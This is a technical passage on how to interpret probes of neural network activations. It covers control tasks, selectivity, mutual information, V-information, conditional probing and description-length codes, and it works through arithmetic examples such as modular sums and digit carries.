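The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the control task. Its advantage in tagging may therefore come from its greater ability to memorize. The linear probe also memorized a lot, since its 71.2% accuracy on the control task is far above what guessing would achieve with 45 labels.

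Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped at some settings. Training on about 10% or 1% of the 39,832 sentences also helped, which suggests that the probe needs fewer examples to learn tagging than to memorize random labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

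Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers. The linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from layer 1 (97.2%) than from layer 2 (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Layer 1 is closer to the input, so a probe can recognize individual words more easily, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech. Layer 1's higher accuracy may therefore reflect better access to word identity.

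The same reasoning applies to the untrained baseline. A nonlinear probe scored 97.1% on a network with random weights and 97.0% on ELMo's layer 2, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the random network and 8.8 on layer 2. The probe on layer 2 therefore probably relied less on recognizing words, so the similar accuracies don't show that training added nothing. Hewitt's blog post about the method, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, describes the selectivity result in the comparison between layers as consistent with the word-identity explanation, not as confirmation of it.

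### Negative selectivity

In a second task, the probe had to find which word each word depends on in the sentence's syntax tree. The control task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. A nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. A more restricted bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task.

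*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity at every training checkpoint of two models when it probed for the length of syntactic links and the depth of words in the syntax tree. These properties depend mostly on context, while the control labels depend only on word identity, which is easy to read from the residual stream. Selectivity still rose throughout training, which suggests that the syntactic information became more accessible.

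Selectivity can also exceed the score on the real task. This happened in the same study when probes predicted statistics about word sequences, because the control probe could not predict labels for unseen words and scored below zero. Neither the sign nor the size of selectivity has a fixed meaning across tasks. Selectivity is more useful for comparing probes on the same task, control and activations.

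### Is memorization a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs a baseline but objected to this one. Their first objection was that control accuracy measures how well a probe memorizes words, not its complexity in general. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. A lookup table with no learned parameters can therefore solve the task about as well as any probe can, by returning the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new.

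They also asked why researchers should penalize memorization, since learning a language involves memorizing words. The objection is reasonable for parts of speech, where knowing that "the" is an article is part of the skill, but it is weaker for an intermediate value. If a probe recognizes the pair (3, 4) and recalls 7 from the researcher's labels, its success doesn't show whether the model added the numbers.

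Their third objection is that low selectivity does not show that information is absent. On syntax trees, the nonlinear probe was more accurate than the bilinear one despite its lower selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang accept that some of ELMo's information about trees is unavailable to a bilinear function. A researcher who always chose the most selective probe would miss that information. More generally, a probe that can memorize may still read a value that the model has stored, so low selectivity does not show whether the probe's accuracy comes from memorization or from the stored value.

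Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, because they define probing as estimating how much information the activations carry about the labels. Under that definition, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the answer in the activations.

But researchers usually want to know how easy the information is to extract. Hewitt's blog post compares a flexible probe to an image classifier trained on a camera's photographs. The classifier's success would not show that the camera had learned to classify images. The post states the probing hypothesis in terms of accessibility, as the claim that a specified family of functions, trained in a specified way on a specified dataset, can predict the property in new examples better from the model's activations than from a baseline representation.

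Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work pursue ease of extraction, but they point out that it is hard to define. Counting a probe's layers is not enough, because even a single hidden layer is very expressive if it has enough units. Selectivity is only a partial answer, since it measures how easily a probe can memorize labels. Another attempt to define ease of extraction uses description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help.

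### Randomizing the labels or the activations

Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different baseline, the control function, which keeps the real labels but removes information from the activations. For example, it can replace each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, which discards context. The gain is how much prediction improves when the full activations are used instead.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that the two methods are closely related if both use prediction loss instead of accuracy. They start by splitting a probe's loss into three parts:

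loss = uncertainty in the labels − information in the activations + the probe's shortfall

The shortfall measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A low loss can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that Hewitt and Liang were right to distinguish these two explanations.

Subtracting the real task's loss from the control's loss gives an estimate of the information in the activations. Whether the control randomizes the labels or the activations, the error in this estimate is, apart from constants, the probe's shortfall on the real task minus its shortfall on the control. The two methods are therefore equivalent if the control labels are independent of the activations. The equivalence is only approximate for Hewitt and Liang's control task, whose labels are not fully independent because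 an activation reveals the word and the word determines the label.

Zhu and Rudzicz also tested more than 10,000 probe configurations on part-of-speech tagging with a multilingual version of BERT. They ranked the configurations by selectivity and by gain, and the two rankings correlated at 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They describe this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within a single method gave similar correlations. But all these correlations are low, so the choice of measure can change which probe looks best. They did not compare the two methods using loss for both, which would have tested their proof directly.

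### Three controls for a modular sum

With intermediate values, the main worry is that the probe computes the value itself. A random-label control doesn't address this worry, because it measures only whether the probe can memorize. Suppose a model answers questions such as "What is (5 + 4) × 3 mod 7?", where each operand is a whole number from 0 to 6. If a and b are the first two operands, the intermediate value is (a + b) mod 7, which is 2 here. Suppose also that a probe recovers this value with 95% accuracy from the activation at the token after b. There are 49 possible pairs (a, b), and each occurs in many prompts with different third operands and wordings.

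Three controls test different explanations for the 95%:

| Control | Error it detects | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A random label for each pair (a, b) | The probe recognizes the pair and looks up its label | Misses a probe that adds |
| Pairs left out of the probe's training | The same lookup | Misses a probe that adds |
| (a − b) mod 7 in place of (a + b) mod 7 | The probe does the arithmetic | Scores can tie even if the model has computed the sum |

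#### Random labels for pairs

For this control, we give each pair a random label from 0 to 6 and keep it fixed in every prompt, so the pair (5, 4) might always get 6. If the same kind of probe scores 90% on these labels, it can recognize pairs and memorize a label for each, so it could have recovered the sum the same way. A score near chance, which is one in seven or about 14%, would make such memorization unlikely.

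A pair must keep the same label each time it recurs, or the probe has nothing to memorize. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of individual examples in a three-way classification task, and accuracy fell to 0.332, almost exactly chance. No probe, however expressive, could predict such labels on new examples. The result can reveal faults in the test, such as answers leaking into the training data, but it does not measure what the probe can do. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question a random label, which has the same limitation unless the same questions recur in the test data.

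The random labels should also follow any pattern the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore used a control that shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the study's main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other, so they were using information beyond position.

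A probe can have high selectivity even if it computes the target itself. Suppose an activation holds two digits from 0 to 9 separately and the target is their sum. A linear regression probe gets an R² of 1 by adding them. If each of the 100 pairs gets a random label instead, the same probe gets an R² of only about 0.02 on average, because it has only two weights, one for each digit. Its selectivity, the difference between the two R² values, is about 0.98, although the model has not added the digits. This is a counterexample to the claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

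Low selectivity can also be misleading. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B problems that required it to write out the sum or difference of two digits. One token before the model wrote this value, probes could read it almost perfectly. But probes could also read four random functions of the two digits with 99–100% accuracy, because the activation identified which two digits the problem used. Selectivity measured against these random functions would have been close to zero, even though the model was about to write the correct value.

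#### Held-out pairs

The second control trains the probe on 39 of the 49 pairs and tests it on the other 10. A probe that only looks up the answer for each pair would fail this test, but a probe that does the addition itself can still pass. The test pairs must be held out of the probe's training data. Darade and Thorat held pairs out of the language model's training, which tests instead whether the model has memorized its answers.

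Combining this split with random labels is of little use. A probe can't predict the random label of an unseen pair better than chance, so selectivity becomes roughly the real accuracy minus chance. *Steerable but Not Decodable* combined them. It kept each input's shuffled label the same across eight prompt templates but tested the probe only on inputs left out of training. It counted a prediction as correct if the label was among the probe's top ten, so the control scores could measure how easy that scoring rule was to satisfy, but not how much the probe could memorize.

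#### An equally hard function

To test whether the probe is doing the arithmetic itself, we can train it on (a − b) mod 7, which isn't needed to answer the question. If the activation holds a and b separately, the probe should do equally well on subtraction and addition, given the same amount of training data. This is because a linear or multilayer probe can switch from one to the other by flipping the sign of the weights that read b and relabeling its outputs.

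If the activation holds only the sum, the probe would score 100% on (a + b) mod 7. It would score only 14% on (a − b) mod 7, because each possible difference is equally likely given the sum. The differences are equally likely only if the modulus is odd. With mod 10, the sum and difference are always both even or both odd, so the sum alone would raise accuracy on the difference from 10% to 20%.

If a probe scored 95% on the sum and 94% on the difference, the original 95% would not be evidence that the model added. If it scored only 40% on the difference, the 95% would be evidence that the model computed the sum. But a tie wouldn't show that the sum is absent, because if the activation holds a, b and their sum, a flexible probe can read the sum and compute the difference, reaching 100% on both. A linear probe is less likely to tie, because it can't compute either remainder exactly from separate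 codes for a and b.

### Matched functions in a navigation language

Jin and Rinard (2023) describe the most developed published control of this kind in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer to write programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each prompt showed five grids before and after a program ran, and the model had to write a program that produced the changes. The intermediate values were the robot's position and direction after each command, and whether it then faced an obstacle. The model's training data contained none of these intermediate states.

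Probes could partly recover the program states, but the activations might have held only the starting grid and the list of commands, leaving the probe to run the program. Random labels would not test this explanation, because they would also destroy the step-by-step structure that lets a probe run a program. Jin and Rinard instead changed what the commands meant. In one version they swapped left and right turns, and in another they reassigned all five commands, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They reran the model's programs under each set of meanings and trained new probes on the original activations to predict the new states.

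The scores for the robot's current state, which combine accuracy on the three properties, were as follows:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

If the activations had held only a list of commands, the probes should have learned each set of meanings about equally well. All three probes did best on the original meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represented the robot's state. The two-layer network scored only 1.7 points higher on the original meanings than on those with left and right swapped, so most of its score could have come from the probe's own computation. A flexible probe may also convert a stored state into its mirror image, which would shrink the gap even if the model had computed that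 state.

The control also removed a misleading result from early in training, when the model wrote only a few different programs. Probes scored well then because they had little to learn. They scored just as well with left and right swapped, so the difference between the scores was close to zero.

The functions are not perfectly matched, though. Two of the five commands turn the robot under the original meanings, but four do when all commands are reassigned, so a probe that runs the program has more turns to track. The prompt also shows the final grids, which the original meanings produced. An activation that only recorded the prompt could give more clues to the robot's original path than to the altered ones. Each difference could produce part of the gap even if the model computed no intermediate state.

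### Swapping the operation or the training target

Some functions may be easier to read from activations than others, whatever the model computes. Shalev Merin addresses this by comparing prompts that ask for a + b with otherwise identical prompts that ask for a − b. If the probe reads the sum 20 points better than the difference on addition prompts, and still 16 points better on subtraction prompts, then the sum is easier to read. If the model computes what the prompt asks for, the probe should read the difference better on subtraction prompts.

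The first version of this test compared probe accuracies and failed in a case where the right answer was known. Just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the result, the requested operation's average advantage in accuracy was only 0.017. The probes could read every function of the pair almost perfectly, so their accuracies could barely differ.

The second version measured how strongly the activations varied with each candidate value. It first removed the variation that the individual digits explained, then calculated the share of the rest that each candidate explained. A probe may read two values perfectly even though one has a much larger effect on the activation. This version detected the requested operation in new tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It gave no false positives in 420 simulated cases where the activations contained copies of the inputs and generic mixtures of them, and one false positive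 in 270 cases of another kind.

Shalev Merin then applied the test to Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers several times, on problems with an unwritten intermediate value a + b. Just before the last digit of the answer, the activations followed the requested operation, but only narrowly, and the value accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variation. The test could not distinguish a stored a + b from the final answer combined with the third number, c. If the answer is a + b − c, for example, a decoder can compute a + b by adding c to the answer, even if the model has not stored a + b. Testing earlier positions can help rule this out, and the experiment found no running total before the model had read c.

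Another approach keeps the probe's target the same and changes what the model learned to compute. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained four-layer transformers on strings of two kinds of brackets. One group learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and the other the number of open brackets. Jiang then probed both groups for the bracket type, using examples on which simple counts and the last four tokens did not help predict it.

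At the third of the four layers, a linear probe scored 96.1% on the first group and 54.3% on the second, where guessing gives 50%. The inputs, probe and target were the same for both groups, so the probe could not have worked out the bracket type by itself from information common to both. A nonlinear probe scored 96.9% on the first group and 52.5% on models trained on a two-way version of the counting task. The contrast did not reproduce in models with 1.4 billion parameters, and Jiang limits the claim to the small models. A larger model may make the bracket type readable even when its training task doesn't require it.

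## Mutual information and usable information

Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Mutual information instead measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the intermediate value.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If v takes each possible value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(v) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a value known in advance has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(v | h) is the uncertainty that remains on average once we know the activation h. Mutual information is the difference:

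I(v; h) = H(v) − H(v | h)

For example, let a and b each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let s = a + b. The sum is 0 in a quarter of cases, 1 in half and 2 in a quarter, so H(s) is 1.5 bits. If the activation records only a, then s is equally likely to be a or a + 1. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information between s and the activation is 0.5 bits. If the activation records both a and b, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1.5 bits. It is also 1.5 bits if the activation records only s, so mutual information is the same whether or not the model has added the two numbers.

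### The argument for the most accurate probe

The objections that Pimentel and colleagues raised to control tasks in 2020 rest on a three-step argument:

1. The aim of probing is to find out how much information activations carry about a property, and mutual information is the natural measure of that.
2. Nobody can calculate H(v | h) directly, because the true probabilities are unknown, but any probe gives an upper bound on it. A probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the correct value. This equals H(v | h) plus a KL divergence, which is never negative. Therefore I(v; h) ≥ H(v) − cross-entropy.
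3. The better the probe's probabilities, the tighter this bound. Researchers should therefore always prefer the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

Suppose a probe on the activation that records both a and b always gives the correct sum a probability of 0.8. Its cross-entropy is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, so the activation carries at least 1.5 − 0.32 = 1.18 bits about s. A better probe would raise the estimate toward 1.5 bits, but no probe could exceed 1.5 bits on average. The bound applies only to held-out prompts.

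The second and third steps are mathematically sound, so distinguishing between reading a value and learning the task requires rejecting the first.

### Why every intermediate value counts as present

Pimentel and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the first step hard to accept. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions, so that some function can recover the sentence from its activations. According to the data-processing inequality, applying a function to data can't increase its mutual information with anything else. Neither the step from sentence to activations nor the step back can therefore add information about a label t:

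I(t; sentence) ≥ I(t; activations) ≥ I(t; sentence)

The first and last terms are the same, so the activations hold exactly as much information about t as the sentence does.

They defended the assumption by pointing out that sentences are countable but vectors are uncountable, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector. A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues supports the assumption more strongly for models that process text from left to right. Their proof treats the distance between the final states of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, then show that gradient descent can't move the weights into the probability-zero set. The proof requires smooth activation functions such as GELU,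 and it doesn't cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to lower precision.

An intermediate value is a function of the prompt, so H(v | prompt) = 0. Wherever an activation identifies the prompt, I(v; h) equals H(v), its maximum. For the 7 in (3 + 4) × 5, this has some odd consequences:

- The input vectors together hold full information about 7 before the first layer has computed anything.
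- The activation at "=" holds full information about 7 from the output of the first layer onwards.
- An untrained model holds as much information about 7 as a trained one, because the theorem also applies at initialization.
- The model's final output probabilities may hold it too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to output distributions, while noting that real models compute with finite precision.

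If a and b are random digits from 0 to 9, the entropy of a + b is 4.03 bits, so a perfect probe would measure 4.03 bits at every layer of every such model. The figure depends only on how the researcher chose the prompts. Pimentel and colleagues similarly conclude that we would learn about the language from a perfect syntax probe, but not about the model's representations.

### What BERT added to a word-level baseline

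Pimentel and colleagues found that, in practice, the estimates also depend on how hard the information is to extract. They probed a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 deep networks for each estimate and keeping the best. Their main baseline was fastText, which gives each word the same vector regardless of the sentence it appears in.

One task was to label the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. In English, these labels had an entropy of 4.48 bits. The fastText vectors left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so BERT's gain was 0.55 bits, or 12% of the labels' entropy. This was the largest gain in any of the eleven languages. The fastText baseline already accounted for 3.48 bits, so the 12% figure doesn't mean that BERT's activations contained little syntactic information.

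For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five languages, by less than 9%. It did worse in the other six, by 4.2% in Turkish. In theory BERT cannot do worse, since its activation identifies the word and so holds at least as much information as the word's fixed vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to finite training data, which left the probes on BERT further from their theoretical best.

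### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that builds in a limit on the decoder. We first choose a family V of decoders. Each decoder f takes an activation h and assigns a probability f[h](v) to each possible value. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family can achieve, or approach:

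H_V(v | h) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[h](v)

V-information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best guess the family can make without the activation:

I_V(h → v) = H_V(v) − H_V(v | h)

The decoder family has to include decoders that ignore the activation, for example by setting their weights on it to zero, so that V-information is never negative.

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, and every intermediate value again counts as present. For a linear regression family with a fixed error variance, V-information is proportional to R² times the variance of v, so the R² of a linear probe estimates V-information on a different scale.

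Processing can increase V-information by performing computation that the decoders in V cannot. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The message and its decrypted text have the same mutual information with the topic, because unlimited computation could break the code. But ordinary text classifiers can predict the topic only from the decrypted text. Similarly, a layer that multiplies a by b makes the product available to a linear decoder.

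V-information about an intermediate value can rise from one layer to the next even when mutual information is already at its maximum because the activation identifies the prompt. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) uses V-information to track how easily a model family can predict the correct answer from each layer's hidden states.

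V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for high-dimensional vectors. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of examples. The bound is looser for more expressive families of decoders, which can overfit.

### The two-bit example in bits

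State 1 holds a and b, each coded as +1 or −1. The two values of v = ab are equally common, so H(v) is 1 bit. Since a and b determine v, the mutual information between the state and v is also 1 bit.

Now let V be the family of logistic probes. A logistic probe calculates z = w₁a + w₂b + t and gives v = +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its loss on each example is log₂(1 + e^(−vz)). Because v = ab and a² = b² = 1,

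vz = w₁b + w₂a + t·ab

Over the four equally common cases, a, b and ab each average 0, so vz averages 0 whatever the weights. Because the loss is a convex function of vz, the average loss is at least its value at vz = 0, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. A probe with all its weights at zero achieves this. The best logistic probe therefore has the same loss as random guessing, and V-information is 0 bits.

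A linear threshold can still be right 75% of the time on the same state. The logistic probe with z = a + b − 1 makes the same guesses as this threshold. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.45 bits on each of the three correct guesses and 4.40 bits on the wrong guess at (−1, −1), where z = −3. The average is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing at random. Unlike accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally, cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

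The result of 0 bits also depends on how the decoder family assigns probabilities. Suppose a decoder applies the threshold, then assigns its guess a probability equal to how often that guess is correct. A guess of +1 is always right, and a guess of −1 is right two thirds of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so V-information is 0.31 bits. So a small positive value is not evidence that the network has multiplied a by b, even when the decoder is a linear threshold.

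State 2 holds a, b and v. A logistic probe can put weight k on v and weight 0 on a and b, which gives a loss of log₂(1 + e^(−k)). This loss is about 0.01 bits at k = 5 and approaches 0 as k grows, so V-information is 1 bit. A penalty on large weights would keep the estimate slightly below 1 bit.

| Activation | Mutual information | V-information, logistic probes | V-information, networks with two hidden units |
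|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: (a, b) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| State 2: (a, b, v) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

For this family and this value, V-information separates the two states. It can't separate them when the value is a sum, because a linear regression probe can compute the sum from a and b. The network may also have computed v even when V-information is 0, since logistic probes score the same on the scrambled product in state 3 as they do on state 1.

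### Limits on parameters and data

A family can also be limited by its number of parameters. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) argues that a small probe can't reach high accuracy by itself. Random binary labels for N examples contain N bits. If the probe's parameters can store only P bits and the model contains no information about the labels, training accuracy should fall towards chance as N grows. High accuracy would then show that the model's existing parameters contain information about the labels.

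This reasoning rules out memorizing random labels, but the rule for an intermediate value can be very short. The network with two hidden units that computes v from state 1 needs only nine parameters and is right on any number of examples. The information comes from a and b, which the model has merely copied from its input.

V-information is defined using the best decoder in the family, but finding that decoder may take more data than a researcher has. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines a measure that depends on the number of training examples. A probe starts with a prior that doesn't use the activation, is updated on N examples, and then predicts new labels. The measure, called Bayesian mutual information, is how much the activation improves those predictions. Under certain conditions, it approaches V-information as N grows without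 limit.

With little data, this measure can be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell found that for languages with very few labelled examples, probes using BERT's large vectors overfitted and predicted labels worse than a simple distribution that ignored the activations. A probe trained on a few dozen arithmetic prompts could fail in the same way on a sum that the model had stored in an accessible form. Plotting the measure against the number of training examples would show whether more examples help. Description length also accounts for the amount of data, by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels.

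### Conditional probing

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reject the idea that probing should estimate mutual information. They point out that a function assigning a unique integer to every sentence would preserve as much information as BERT does, although BERT's vectors are more useful. Their method measures what an activation adds to a baseline, such as the input embeddings.

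The usual approach is to train one probe on the activation and another on the baseline, and subtract the second score from the first. This can hide useful information if the activation contains only what the baseline lacks. Conditional probing therefore gives the baseline to both probes:

conditional score = performance on (B, h) − performance on (B, 0)

The zeros take the place of the activation. If performance is negative cross-entropy, the score estimates the conditional V-information:

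I_V(h → v | B) = H_V(v | B) − H_V(v | B, h)

Let a and b be digits from 0 to 9, with every pair equally common, and let v be the last digit of their sum. Suppose the activation holds only the carry c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. Then v = a + b − 10c. For 7 + 5, for example, the carry is 1 and v is 2. Linear regression gives the following results:

| Input to the probe | R² for v |
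|---|---|
| a and b | 0 |
| c | 0.33 |
| a, b and c | 1 |

The activation scores 0.33 under simple subtraction and 1 under conditional probing. The score of 1 is correct in that the activation supplies everything a linear decoder needs beyond the inputs. But it doesn't mean the activation holds v, because ten different digits can't be recovered from a carry of 0 or 1. A high conditional score should therefore be reported alongside the score for the activation alone.

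The opposite problem arises when v is an ordinary sum of a and b. If B contains a and b in linear form, the baseline already predicts v perfectly, so the conditional score is 0 even if the model has computed the sum and stored it. As with the input-embedding baseline, B has to include the vectors for every token that v depends on.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes with a softmax output to compare ELMo's two contextual layers again. On fine-grained part-of-speech tags, the first layer's advantage over the input embeddings was 0.20 bits and the second layer's was 0.16. With conditional probing, the layers scored 0.21 and 0.20 bits. The narrower gap supports Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that the first layer did better mainly because it made word identity more accessible. For grammatical relations, a larger gap remained, with conditional scores of 1.00 and 0.87 bits.

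In the transformer RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers when measured by simple subtraction. Conditional probing showed that the information already available in the input embeddings faded, while the rest persisted much deeper.

### Comparing layers and datasets

Conditional V-information can also compare two sets of activations. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task to the other. They show that the result depends on the family V, since representations can appear different with a restricted decoder and identical with a more expressive one.

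For example, an unrestricted decoder gets no more information about v from states 1 and 2 together than from either one alone. A logistic probe gains 1 bit about v when state 2 is added to state 1, but nothing when state 1 is added to state 2. If the two states came from successive layers, this asymmetry would indicate that the step between them had made v linearly accessible.

A conditional score can also change because the data changed. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The best way to weight the studies depends on how much their true effects differ, which the model has to infer. Garg probed for the total precision of the studies, a quantity needed for this estimate. When the test data shifted so that sampling noise dominated, the R² gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

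This looked like a failure in the model's representation, but the largest possible gain, which Garg calls the headroom, had also fallen, from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations supplied about 95% of it in both cases. The headroom is the difference between a ceiling, the best prediction from the full input, and a floor, the best prediction from a restricted part of it. Garg applied such a floor to four well-known studies of language models and found that some of their claims held up, while the input text largely explained others.

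For an intermediate value v, the ceiling is an R² of 1 because the prompt determines v. If the restricted input includes every number needed to calculate v, the floor is also 1, which leaves no headroom. Garg's definition allows any function of the inputs, so it has the same problem as mutual information. To get a useful comparison, researchers have to leave some of the inputs out of the floor or restrict the decoder.

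### Choosing the decoder by what the model could read

None of these measures determines which family V should be. The four principles that Pimentel and colleagues list in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* differ in what they imply for an intermediate value:

| Principle | Reason for it | What it implies for an intermediate value |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity: use a linear probe | The final layer is linear, so the network has to make information linearly separable for it | A sum counts as present when a and b are linearly encoded; an exact product usually has to be computed first |
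| Maximum information: use as complex a probe as extraction requires | Probing should measure all the information in the activations | Every intermediate value counts as present wherever the activation identifies the prompt |
| Easy extraction: use the simplest probe that doesn't lose performance | Probing should measure how easily information can be extracted | Presence is a matter of degree, and depends on how we measure simplicity |
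| Architectural bottleneck: copy the form of a model component | A component can use only what its architecture can extract | A value can be available to one component and unavailable to another |

The fourth principle includes the first as a special case, because copying the final layer gives a linear probe. It also approaches the second if the component is expressive enough to extract everything.

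Pimentel and colleagues applied it to attention heads, which compare activations at different positions. An attention head gives each pair of positions i and j the score

α_ij = (K h_i) · (Q h_j)

where K and Q are matrices, and then converts the scores to weights with a softmax. The researchers trained new K and Q matrices, using the resulting weights to assign probabilities to syntax trees. BERT's best layer gave 90% of the estimated information, compared with 89% for ALBERT and 82% for RoBERTa, two related models. An untrained network gave much less.

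Forcing K and Q to be equal, as in some earlier syntax probes, lowered the best English result from 28 bits to 23. A probe more restricted than the component it stands for can therefore make information look less available to the model than it is.

Whether an intermediate value counts as present depends on which component would use it. A component that can only apply a linear map and a softmax would extract 0 bits about v from state 1 and 1 bit from state 2. A feed-forward step with at least two hidden units could extract 1 bit from either state, because it could do the multiplication. An attention head could also multiply two numbers stored at different positions. If h_i holds a and h_j holds b, suitable matrices K and Q make the score α_ij equal to ab.

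A high score under this principle therefore shows that a component could obtain v from the activations, but not that earlier layers had already computed it. The score is also only an upper limit on what the component extracts, as Pimentel and colleagues emphasize. The trained component has one particular set of weights, which may not use v.

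## Description length and the cost of decoding

V-information depends on the best decoder in a family, however hard that decoder is to find. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that includes that difficulty. This measure, the codelength, is the number of bits needed to send the correct values to someone who already has the activations.

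### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's activations h₁, …, h_n, but only Alice knows the intermediate values v₁, …, v_n. She wants to send Bob these values in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible values and she ignores the activations, she can use the uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per value.

Alice can send fewer bits if she and Bob share a probe that assigns each possible value a probability p(v | h). An optimal code then uses −log₂ p(v_i | h_i) bits for the i-th value. A value that the probe assigns a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one that it assigns 99% takes about 0.01 bits. The total number of bits is the probe's cross-entropy loss, summed over the examples.

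Alice also has to send Bob the trained probe, or what he needs to train it himself, and those bits count toward the total. A probe that has memorized a large table of labels takes more bits to send than one that applies a simple rule. Voita and Titov use two codes, which account for these bits differently.

### The variational code

Alice could send the probe's weights as ordinary numbers, but that would waste bits, because most weights don't need to be precise. In the variational code, she and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training then finds a second distribution β that minimizes the total codelength:

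L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_(θ∼β) [ Σ log₂ p_θ(v_i | h_i) ]

The KL divergence is the description length of the probe. The rest is the average description length of the values, given a probe with weights θ drawn from β.

For example, suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight that keeps this distribution after training adds no bits to the probe's description. A weight with mean 1 adds 3.3 bits if its standard deviation is 0.1 and 6.6 bits if it is 0.01. The length of the description therefore depends on how precise the weights have to be, and a probe with a million weights can have a short description if only a few of them matter. Voita and Titov chose a prior that encourages training to remove whole units, so the size of the final probe also indicates how complex the labels are.

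### The online code

In the online code, also called the prequential code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on the form of the probe, its starting weights and its training procedure, and then proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the first block of values with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on all the values sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block.
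4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every value.

Let t_i be the number of values that Bob has after block i, and let θ_i be the weights after training on them. With S blocks, the codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_(i=1…S−1) log₂ p_θi(values t_i + 1 to t_(i+1) | their activations)

Suppose Alice has 1,000 values to send, each a digit from 0 to 9, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block costs 100 × log₂ 10 = 332 bits. The rest of the cost depends on how quickly the probe learns:

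| Block | Values | Fast learner, bits per value | Fast learner, total | Slow learner, bits per value | Slow learner, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.32 | 332 | 3.32 | 332 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 3.3 | 330 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 3.0 | 600 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
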